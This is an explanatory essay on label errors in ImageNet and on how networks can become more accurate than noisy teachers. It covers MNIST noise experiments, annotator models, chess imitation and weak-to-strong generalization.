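Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have grown over time. The organisers' 2014 paper found about 5 wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, or 0.3%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found 150 photographs out of 10,000 for which none of its annotators chose the official label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a program picked out suspicious labels and experts then checked them. They found errors in 41.4% of these labels and in 16.0% of a sample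 that the program had not flagged. These figures are so much higher partly because the experts counted it as an error if a second category also applied.

In the most thorough and most recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score their networks. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Many other labels were right but incomplete, because a third of the photographs show more than one category. If a photograph of a desk shows both a mouse and a keyboard but is labelled only "computer mouse", a network that answers "computer keyboard" is marked wrong under the usual scoring. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and a second round of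 checks was still under way, so the exact figures may change a little.

An error rate of 12% is larger than most of the differences between people and networks reported in these tests. It makes small leads on the original labels meaningless, but it does not invalidate the results of Shankar and colleagues, who made their own answer key. Label errors can also hide real differences between networks. When Volkov and colleagues left out the photographs with no valid category and rescored the rest, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 91%. Among photographs with one correct category and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. EVA-02 may have learned some of the labelling habits along with the categories. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had already raised this concern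 in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), after collecting new labels from people and finding that networks' recent gains looked substantially smaller on them.

New labels do not settle the question, because people made those too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) studied photographs whose original label their annotators had rejected. They compared the annotators' new labels with the answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Where these differed, the annotators looked again at the old label, their own new one and the answers of two models, shown in random order without saying where each came from. In about half of the disputes, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Across all the photographs with a rejected label, including those not in dispute, GPT-4o's score rose from 34% to 55% with no change to the model.

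GPT-4o may have noticed things that the annotators had overlooked. But people may also accept a plausible name too readily when they see it among the options, and the study had no independent check on the annotators' second judgement. The study mostly left out wild animals that are hard to tell apart, and a second look by the same non-experts would have meant little for those. For the snake, the decisive evidence was where the photographer worked.

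### How things stand in 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 belong to a family of models that did not exist when Karpathy took his test. In the usual design, described in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), one network turns the picture into numbers, a small connector converts them, and a language model trained on text produces the answer. Such a model can give any answer in words, so its score depends heavily on how the question is put. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 625 photographs, scored against the original labels. It was right 99.6% of the time when choosing between the label and three random categories, 90.7% with three easily confused alternatives, and 74.7% with all 1,000 names to choose from. A near-perfect score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would name things without help.

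General models still trail specialised networks on this task. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on the corrected labels, compared with 89.0% for the best version of SigLIP 2, a network trained to match pictures with text, and 77.6% for GPT-5.4. Volkov and colleagues did not give people the same test. The best of Shankar's labellers reached 97%, but that score is not comparable because the study used a different answer key and a sample of the photographs.

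The general models are weak at telling breeds and species apart, which was GoogLeNet's great strength. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested several of them on birds and other wildlife at increasingly fine levels of classification. The accuracy of every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell as the categories became narrower, and at the finest level the models struggled to separate closely related species. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) cites earlier tests in which such models did worse on fine distinctions than CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It attributes this to a poor fit between the models' picture network and their language model.

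Some results for LLaVA, an open model of this type, support that explanation. A simple classifier that used the output of LLaVA's picture network named the breed correctly for 81.2% of a set of dog photographs. It was correct for 78.1% when it used the same output after conversion for the language model. For birds the drop was larger, from 79.8% to 73.2%. After extra training on such questions, LLaVA itself reached 86.5% on the dogs and 85.6% on the birds. The picture network's output evidently contained a good deal of information about breeds that the complete model was not using before that training.

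With enough labelled photographs, a specialised network can do better still. In *VIsipedia*, a lecture on linking pictures to encyclopaedia articles, Perona (2019) judged that machines had overtaken people at expert-level visual classification in 2017, based partly on his own group's work on birds. His network had an error rate of about 3% with 10,000 training photographs, but each tenfold cut in the number of photographs multiplied that rate by 2.5 to 3. At that rate, 100 photographs would leave it wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Birdwatchers told Perona that they need three to ten photographs to learn a new species. The network's need for many more matters because most species are rarely photographed. In a collection of about a million bird pictures, only 216 of the world's 10,000 or so species had a thousand each.

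Changed conditions still reduce accuracy, more for some models than for others. The 2026 audit marked photographs in which the object appears as a toy, drawing or other imitation, the kind that had misled GoogLeNet but not Karpathy. EfficientNetV2, a conventional image network, scored 88.8% on all photographs with a single category but 79.0% on the marked ones. EVA-02 fell from 91.5% to 87.3% and GPT-5.4 from 77.9% to 75.6%. There were only 410 such photographs, so GPT-5.4's small drop could be chance.

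Removing the surroundings had a far larger effect. Volkov and colleagues cut out each marked object and showed the models only the cut-outs. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, while Google's general model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, finishing slightly ahead. A specialised network's lead on whole photographs may therefore depend partly on the object's usual setting. However, many of the cut-outs were small, and people might have found them hard too.

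Tests of changed conditions also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. They inferred this from photographs on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, which is weaker evidence than a check by hand. The five-person study is less vulnerable to this problem because it included its own review of the ImageNetV2 labels, and it still found that the networks lost accuracy and the people did not.

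### What the name of a category leaves out

Perona became interested in the subject when his father-in-law emailed him a photograph of a mushroom he had found on a walk on Long Island and asked whether he could eat it. Perona suspected not, but he couldn't name the species, so he couldn't look it up. It was *Amanita pantherina*, and Wikipedia's article on it said it was poisonous. A network that sorts mushrooms could have given him the name, but he would still have needed the article to learn that the mushroom was poisonous, because the photograph didn't show that.

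A cat classifier is limited in the same way. A network trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 scores, one for each category, and none of them stands for having a heart, purring or descending from other cats. Its training could not have taught it these things. If cats were the robots from Mars that Putnam imagined, but looked the same in photographs, the same pictures and labels would produce exactly the same weights. The trainer could not tell the difference from the photographs either, but like the gamekeeper, she knows more about the animals than photographs show, and she could have one X-rayed to find out.

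The classifier chooses a category but, unlike the networks in Yudkowsky's example, doesn't predict unseen properties from it. A designer could add an output for "purrs" and have the trainer apply that label to every cat photograph. But the network would then give high "purrs" scores to the pictures it already scored highly for "cat", so the new output would only duplicate the old one.

Training on text lets a network do more than recognise a category. GPT-5.4 can name the animal in a photograph of a cat and then answer questions about its organs or ancestors. It learned those answers from what people wrote about cats, and its language model could give them without ever having processed a picture of one.

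Training on text can also help with recognition itself. In 2014 the contest organisers gave the example of a featureless container that a person could identify by reading the words "face powder" on it. Volkov and colleagues marked 284 photographs in which the object can be identified only by reading. GPT-5.4 did much better on these than usual, scoring 87.3%, while EfficientNetV2 did much worse than usual, scoring 82.0%.

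The tests of breeds and species show that a model can have a wide range of facts and still give the wrong name. They score only the name, not what the model can say about the animal once it has been identified. In practice, the answer depends on both the name and the facts. If a model misidentified Perona's mushroom as an edible species, it could accurately describe that species and how to cook it, but the advice would still be dangerous.

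## Can a network be more accurate than the labels it learned from?

Audits of ImageNet found many wrong labels in its validation set. The training labels were made in the same kind of way, so networks trained on them presumably learned from many wrong labels. To test whether networks repeat such mistakes, researchers need to know the correct label for each picture and control how many of the training labels are wrong.

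### Handwritten digits with wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, each with its correct label. To imitate a bad teacher, they replaced some of the training labels, chosen at random with a set probability, with one of the other nine digits, also chosen at random. They did this once, before training began. If they had drawn new labels on every pass, the network would have seen each picture with many different labels, and the mistakes on each picture could have cancelled out.

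The network was small, with two convolutional layers, a layer of 32 neurons and ten outputs, one for each digit. It trained on 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used another 10,000 to choose settings such as the size of the corrections. They then tested it against the correct labels for the remaining 10,000. After training on correct labels, the best network misread 1.01% of the test pictures. When half the training labels were wrong, it misread 2.29%, and when 80% were wrong, it misread 8.23%. In both cases, the network was wrong much less often than the labels it learned from. With still less reliable labels, the error rate eventually rose sharply.

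Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the paper, described such an experiment in a podcast interview, Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*. He said "that's how smart students can be smarter than their advisor", because they dismiss half of what the adviser tells them as rubbish and listen to the rest. The analogy fits the result better than the process, because the correction rule is the same for right and wrong labels and the network never dismisses any of them.

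### Why the mistakes cancel out

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 similar pictures of sevens, and half the labels are wrong. About 500 pictures are labelled 7. The remaining 500 labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, so each wrong digit gets about 56, or 5.6% of the total. When a single neuron trained on the verdicts of 100 raters, its output settled at the share who took offence. In the same way, this network's output for 7 settles near 0.5 and its output for each other digit near 0.056. The network picks the digit with the highest output, so it answers 7.

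Unlike the comments with 100 raters, each of these pictures has only one label. The 500 votes for 7 come from 500 different pictures, and they add up only because the network responds to those pictures in a similar way. A network with enough weights could memorise the label of every training picture, including the wrong ones, and would then learn much less about sevens.

When 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the pictures of a 7 are still labeled 7, and each wrong digit gets 8.9%. At 90%, all ten digits get 10% and the labels no longer depend on the picture, so there is nothing to learn. Beyond 90%, the correct digit becomes the rarest label, and a network that fitted the labels well would give it the lowest probability.

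The result also depends on there being ten categories. If a trainer sorts photographs into "cat" and "not cat" and is wrong half the time, she might as well toss a coin. Gish, Silovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks*, worked out the two-category case. Suppose the trainer wrongly labels a share *a* of the cats "not cat" and a share *b* of the other animals "cat". If a picture has a probability *p* of showing a cat, the probability *q* that its label is "cat" is

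*q* = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*.

A network trained on her labels learns *q*. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, *q* rises with *p*, so the network still ranks the pictures correctly. If *a* + *b* equals 1, *q* equals *b* for every picture and the network learns nothing.

The cut-off for answering "cat" may have to change, however. A picture that is equally likely to show a cat or not has *q* = (1 − *a* + *b*)/2. This is 0.5 if the trainer's two error rates are equal, but 0.6 if she misses 10% of the cats and calls 30% of the other animals cats. In the second case, a network that kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 would answer "cat" for any picture with more than a one-in-three chance of showing one. To correct this, someone has to know or estimate her two error rates.

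Mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. Any error in the network's estimate of *q* grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* − *b*) when converted into an estimate of *p*. If both error rates are 49%, that factor is 50. Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the trainer would need roughly 2,500 times as many labels to compensate. Gish and colleagues conclude that any method that estimates *q* accurately enough, not just a neural network, will tolerate random mistakes.

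Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many wrong labels a network can tolerate. They kept all the correct digit labels and added up to 100 random ones for each. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 added, an average of 11 of every 101 labels named the correct digit, compared with 10 for each wrong one. A convolutional network trained on these labels still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. A simpler network, with no layers between input and output, classified only about 40% correctly, so not every network learns well from labels this noisy.

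In Rolnick and colleagues' main experiments, each picture appeared 101 times with different labels, a repetition that Guan and colleagues had avoided. Rolnick and colleagues checked whether this mattered by attaching the random labels to other pictures instead, and the results were essentially the same. They also tried photographs of objects and animals. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network was right about 85% of the time on a set with ten categories. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, a network was right about 70% of the time under the contest's rule, which allows five guesses per picture.

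In another test with 20 random labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the mistakes on the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one.

### What a wrong label is worth

If wrong labels slow learning without preventing it, we can work out how many of them are worth one correct label by measuring how much a label reduces uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely categories conveys one bit, and a choice between ten equally likely digits conveys log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

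After seeing a label that is wrong half the time, we still have some uncertainty. There is a 50% chance that the digit is the one on the label and a 5.6% chance for each of the other nine. To measure the remaining uncertainty, we multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add up the results:

0.5 × log₂ 2 + 9 × 0.056 × log₂ 18 = 2.58 bits.

The label therefore conveys 3.32 − 2.58 = 0.74 bits, so about 4.5 such labels convey as much as one correct label. When labels are wrong 80% of the time, each conveys 0.064 bits, and it takes about 52 to convey as much as one correct label.

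| Labels wrong | Share naming the correct digit | Share naming each wrong digit | Bits per label | Labels worth one correct label | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.32 | 1 | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.74 | 4.5 | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 0.064 | 52 | 8.23% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | No number is enough | About 90% expected, from guessing |

Guan and colleagues checked the 80% case in an appendix. Using natural logarithms, which change the unit but not the ratio, they calculated that 60,000 such labels should be worth 1,148 correct ones. In practice, a network needed about 1,000 correct labels to do equally well. The prediction may be closer still, because the network trained on only 50,000 of the pictures, for which the calculation gives about 960. They didn't test the 50% case there, and the rule assumes that the network makes good use of the information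 in its labels.

If careless labels cost less than a quarter as much as careful ones, the trainer may be better off buying many careless labels that are wrong half the time than a few correct ones. This works only if she has enough pictures to label and the mistakes are random.

### Several judges for each picture

A trainer who is short of pictures can ask several people to label each one. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one of them.

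A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, which wastes information when some judges are better than others. With two categories, a judge who is right 90% of the time on each is nine times as likely to name a category when it is correct as when it is not, so her vote multiplies the odds of that category by 9. The vote of a judge who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. Five such judges who agree multiply the odds by only 7.6, so the better judge's vote should outweigh their five votes combined.

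To weight the judges this way, we need to know how reliable each one is, but there may be no answer key to score them against. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for patient records whose true entries nobody knew. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote. It scores each judge against those answers to estimate how often she gives each label to each category. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

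Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example in which this overrules the majority. We can apply their numbers to the gamekeeper's wood. Suppose 20% of the animals are wildcats, and two judges label an animal "wildcat" while a third labels it "domestic cat". The first two judges label 75% and 65% of real wildcats "wildcat", but they also apply that label to 40% and 30% of domestic cats. The third judge labels 90% of wildcats and 80% of domestic cats correctly. The probability that an animal is a wildcat and gets these three labels is

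0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975,

and the probability that it is a domestic cat and gets them is

0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The animal therefore has an 89% chance of being a domestic cat. This is partly because wildcats are rare, but the chance would still be 66% if both kinds were equally common.

Because the method tracks which mistakes each judge makes, it can also learn from a bad judge. If she always swaps two categories, her labels are as informative as a perfect judge's once we know to swap them back. A judge whose labels have nothing to do with the animal gets no weight.

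Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, combined this procedure with training. Their program learned to classify medical images while estimating both the true labels and the doctors' reliability, so its classification of an image counted as evidence alongside the doctors' labels. The researchers wanted to avoid depending on biopsies, which can settle whether a growth is cancerous but are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

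### Doctors who disagree with themselves

Guan and colleagues applied a related idea to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time. A doctor grading the same photograph a second time repeated her first grade 70.7% of the time.

The training set held 126,522 photographs, graded by 54 eye doctors, some in their last year of training. Most of the doctors graded only a small share. The usual approach is to average the grades for each photograph and train the network on the result. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network 31 separate sets of outputs, one for each of 30 doctors and one for all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. The sets shared most of the network, but each was trained only on photographs that its doctor or group had graded.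 Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues later used the same design to predict who would find a comment offensive.

For a new photograph, the network predicted what each doctor would say and averaged the predictions. In one version, it also learned how much weight to give each doctor. For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 photographs and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. None of their grades went into training.

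| Method | Wrong grades on the test |
|---|---|
| Train on the doctors' average grade | 23.83% |
| Train on labels adjusted for each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor and average the predictions | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor and weight the predictions | 20.58% |

Predicting each doctor's labels separately helped, but adjusting the labels with a method related to Dawid and Skene's hardly did. Guan and colleagues argue that a network learns more when it has to predict more, and that averaging the labels discards the information about which doctor gave which label. They also let the doctors' weights vary by photograph, in case some doctors were better at certain kinds of image, but this didn't improve the results further.

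These results compare networks with one another, so they don't directly show that any of them beat the doctors. But the doctors' disagreements allow a rough comparison. If every photograph has one correct grade, two doctors who grade it differently can't both be right. Pairs of doctors disagreed 44.6% of the time, so on average at least 22.3% of their grades were wrong. The best network was wrong on 20.58% of the test photographs. This suggests it was more accurate than a typical doctor whose grades it learned from, but it was tested on different photographs, which may have been easier.

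### Chess players who are better together

The same reasoning applies to models that learn to imitate people rather than sort pictures. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chess games from Lichess, a free website with about a billion games in the ten months they used. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board or the rules. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

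Zhang and colleagues then had the networks play a chess program at three levels of difficulty, 100 games at each. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Ratings from games against a program may not match ratings against people exactly, but that would hardly explain a gap of 450 points.

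The improvement depended on how the networks chose their moves. Suppose in some position 50% of the players make a good move, 30% make a mediocre one and 20% make a blunder. A perfect imitator makes each move as often as the players do, so it plays like a player picked at random for each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, such an imitator can't do better on average than the best player it imitates.

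Designers can change this with a setting called temperature. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the good move's share rises from 50% to 66%, and at 0.1 it is over 99%. So at a low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues show that the model will beat the best player at some low temperature if, and only if, always playing the most popular move would beat that player.

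They found that lowering the temperature helped mainly in relatively few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably and then make a serious blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most popular one.

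Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because the players it learned from were too much alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips. Their evidence is that moves varied less in the games with the higher rating limit. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

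### Other ways to combine experts

A group can do better than its members without voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes by which a model can outperform everyone it imitates. In "skill denoising", mistakes cancel out. In "skill selection", the model relies on a different expert for each subject, as when a group leaves legal questions to its lawyer. In "skill generalization", the model combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

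They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a network of facts. The facts used invented names, so a language model could not have read them before. For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its most probable answer.

In the tests of selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly in a few areas. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided that the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. If everyone writes equally often about everything, other people's misconceptions about the law may outnumber a lawyer's correct remarks.

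Generalization was much harder. The model might have to say where a film's director was born when one expert knew who directed the film and another knew where that director was born. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which names appeared together. Rewording the facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the director's name, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

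These experiments show what is possible when the experts meet the stated conditions, but not how often real writers meet them, because the researchers built the conditions into the simulation.

### When judges share their mistakes

Majority voting and denoising both depend on errors being independent. The three judges were each right 80% of the time, and their majority vote was right 89.6% of the time only because one judge's mistake didn't make the others more likely to err. If they had all made the same mistakes, their vote would have been right only 80% of the time.

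Partial overlap in the judges' mistakes also limits the majority's accuracy. Suppose all three judges are wrong about the same 10% of the pictures and make independent mistakes on the rest, with each right 80% of the time overall. Their majority is then right about 87% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind brings this closer to 90% but never above it, because every judge is wrong about the shared 10%.

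Real judges tend to err together. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which people had to mark names, and when a name was hard to recognise, several people missed it. Raykar and colleagues admit that their independence assumption is not true in general, since almost every radiologist will recognise an advanced cancer. Dawid and Skene's method can make matters worse, because it estimates each judge's reliability from their agreement with the provisional answers. If most judges share a misconception, it will rate them as reliable and give less weight to a judge who is right.

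A single trainer can also break the condition if her errors follow a pattern. The program that corrupted the digit labels ignored how each seven was written. But a person who mistook every seven with a crossbar for a four would mislabel all of them, and collecting more labels from her would not correct the error.

### Does cancelling mistakes count as knowing more?

In the digits experiment, the network learned from a set of correct labels, some of which had been randomly changed. It became far more accurate than these corrupted labels by recovering the correct information still in them, but it learned nothing about digits that the people who made the original labels did not know.

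A real trainer has no hidden answer key, but she may be in a similar position. A doctor, for example, may grade the same photograph differently on different days. If her errors are random, she could remove many of them by grading it ten times and choosing her most frequent grade. A network trained on enough of her grades might give much the same answer from a single look. It would be more accurate than her labels, as in the second of the five comparisons, but she could have reached the same answers by grading each photograph several times.

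It is harder to say that a network knows more than the whole group it learned from. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess result gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. On their account, the model mostly plays moves that many of the players would have made. Yet none of those players can play at a rating of 1450, and looking at the board again would not tell a player which of her ideas most of the others would reject. The model therefore knows more than each player about which move to make, but it may only have collected what the players knew between them.

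Even if a vote count isn't knowledge, as one could object, the network has to do more than count votes. The digits network reads pictures that nobody has labelled, and most chess positions after about the fifteenth move have occurred only once, so there are no votes to count. The network has to treat different pictures or positions as alike before their labels can support one another, and the trainers never specified which ones to group together. In that respect, it adds something to what they supplied, even when they would accept every answer it gives.

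Generalization comes closest to letting a model exceed the whole group of experts. Neither the expert on films nor the expert on birthplaces could say where a film's director was born, although the answer followed from their combined knowledge. Turing had warned against assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences, and here no single expert even had all the facts. A model that gives the right answer tells both experts something new. In this experiment, the model did so for only about a third of the questions unless it wrote down the intermediate step.

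## Can a network get past its teacher's systematic mistakes?

The random mistakes in the handwritten-digit labels largely cancelled out, but mistakes that follow a pattern don't. Suppose a trainer sorts photographs into "dog" and "not dog" and believes that foxes are dogs. Of every 100 photographs, 50 show dogs, 5 show foxes and 45 show other animals, so 95% of her labels are right. A network that imitates her perfectly will also be right 95% of the time and wrong about every fox.

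Researchers call the source of the labels the teacher and the network trained on them the student. A student can do better than this teacher only if it copies what she gets right without copying her mistake.

### How a student can miss a mistake

Suppose the student has already trained on other pictures and has two useful features. One is 1 for dogs and 0 for every other animal, and the other is 1 for foxes and 0 for every other animal. Its output is

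output = dog weight × dog feature + fox weight × fox feature,

and an output above 0.5 counts as "dog". Both weights start at 0. The correction rule is the one that trained the single neuron, which adds to each weight the error times the feature. In this example, each round of training applies a tenth of the average correction over all the photographs.

The dog weight changes only on photographs of dogs. These make up half of the collection, so each round closes 5% of the remaining gap between the dog weight and 1. Foxes make up 5% of the collection, so each round closes 0.5% of the fox weight's remaining gap. After *n* rounds, the dog weight is 1 − 0.95^*n* and the fox weight is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

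| Rounds | Output for a dog | Output for a fox | Agreement with the trainer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 45% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 95% | 100% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 100% | 95% |

From round 14 to round 138, the student classifies every photograph correctly, although every fox it trained on had the wrong label. After that, it classifies foxes as dogs. The trainer can't tell from her labels when to stop, because the student's agreement with them rises to 100% while its accuracy falls to 95%. Stopping early works here only because foxes are rare. If they were as common as dogs, both weights would rise together.

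Without the fox feature, the output for a fox is 0 however long training lasts, because the student cannot treat foxes as an exception. This limit protects the student completely from the teacher's mistake, so the trainer no longer has to choose when to stop training.

What the student learned earlier can help it either avoid the trainer's mistakes or copy them. If its only feature were 1 for both dogs and foxes, it could never separate them. But a student that can recognise foxes can also learn the trainer's mistake about them more easily. The safest student has a good feature for the correct category and none that matches the mistake.

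### Learning from rules about hair

A well-publicised claim that a program had outdone its teacher came from the University of Toronto in 2016. The university's *Artificial intelligence at U of T* reported that a program for finding hair in photographs had "outperformed its own training by nine per cent". The engineers Parham Aarabi and Wenzhi Guo designed the program to be taught with rules from people instead of labelled examples. The university gives the example that sky is likely to be a shade of blue and near the top of the picture.

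According to the study's abstract, reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *New neural-network algorithm learns directly from human instructions instead of examples* (2016), a classifier based on the rules first sorted small patches of a photograph into three groups: confidently hair, confidently not hair, and doubtful. A neural network then trained on the two confident groups and classified the doubtful patches. Each photograph had its own network, so the network could learn what one person's hair looked like against one background, which no general rule could specify.

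The teacher was the rule-based classifier, so the 9% presumably compares the finished program with the rules alone. The university describes the baseline only as the program's "own training" and doesn't say whether the 9% means percentage points. The abstract omits this figure and reports a 2.2% improvement over the best earlier method of finding hair, which was a rival and not the teacher. The university also claims a 160% improvement over conventional ways of training networks. This can refer to accuracy only if the conventional networks were right less than 39% of the time, since 2.6 times any higher figure would exceed 100%.

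Even if the nine per cent is a fair comparison with the rules, the study doesn't show a network overcoming systematic mistakes. The network trained only on patches the rules had classified confidently, and its advantage came from the doubtful ones. If the rules had confidently classified blue hair as background, the network would have learned to do the same. The trainer with the foxes has no doubts about them, so she would not have set them aside.

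### Small models as teachers

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reported the founding experiment on the wider problem of whether people can train models more capable than themselves. Small language models stood in for the people and taught large ones. All the models had already learned to predict text from a large collection, a stage called pretraining, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation for this as the smallest.

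For each task, they first trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They call this last result the ceiling, and they measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

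Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, write the measure in terms of errors. The error rates here are 40%, 25% and 10%, which give the same result, (40 − 25) / (40 − 10) = 0.5. The measure can exaggerate small differences. If the teacher were right 88% of the time and the ceiling were still 90%, an improvement of one percentage point would also count as half of the gap.

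Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task. The first was to answer questions from 22 standard sets about language, ethics and common sense, which they converted to a choice between two answers. The second was to find the best move in chess puzzles. The third was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, a judgement companies use to train chatbots.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Most successful change to the method |
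|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students | Reward the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Train a chain of increasingly large models |
| Preferred chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Train the student further on the text, without labels |

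Students beat their teachers in almost every combination. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it on chess puzzles. The chess networks that outplayed the people they imitated had learned from many players who made different mistakes. In the puzzles, one small model supplied all the labels, always giving its most probable move, so there were no moves from other players to outnumber its mistakes.

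The chain of models was meant to help when the student was much larger than the teacher. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on. This greatly improved the results in chess, where ordinary training had worked well for small differences in size but badly for large ones. It helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with chatbot answers.

### How much the students copied

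Burns and colleagues also checked whether the students were imitating their teachers' mistakes. They compared how often a student agreed with its teacher with how often the teacher was right. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. They can agree on the correct answer at most 70% of the time, so they must share a mistake on at least 10% of the examples. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students had copied some of the mistakes.

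When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples, as it did with the foxes. Stopping at the best moment instead of at the end raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points on language questions and by about 5 on chatbot answers. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against correct labels, which they describe as cheating. When they used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop on language questions, they lost about 10 of the 15 points.

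One way to resist the teacher without correct labels was to reward the student's confidence. This method adds a term to the training error that reinforces the student's own prediction, even when it contradicts the label. In the fox example, a student that output 0.26 for a fox would be leaning towards "not dog", so the extra term would push the output towards 0 while the trainer's label pulled it towards 1. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable.

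Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model may find it hard to reproduce the errors of a small one. In their early tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate, which supports this explanation.

These students already had much of the ability they needed before they saw the teachers' labels. In another test, the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in front of each question and left the model's weights unchanged. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as after training on correct labels. So the teachers' labels mainly determined which task the students applied their ability to.

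People also wrote the pretraining text, and many of them knew more about the tasks than the small models did. A large model that beats its small teacher may therefore only have caught up with the people who wrote the text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their experiment easier than the situation it imitates, in which no person could have written down what the model knows.

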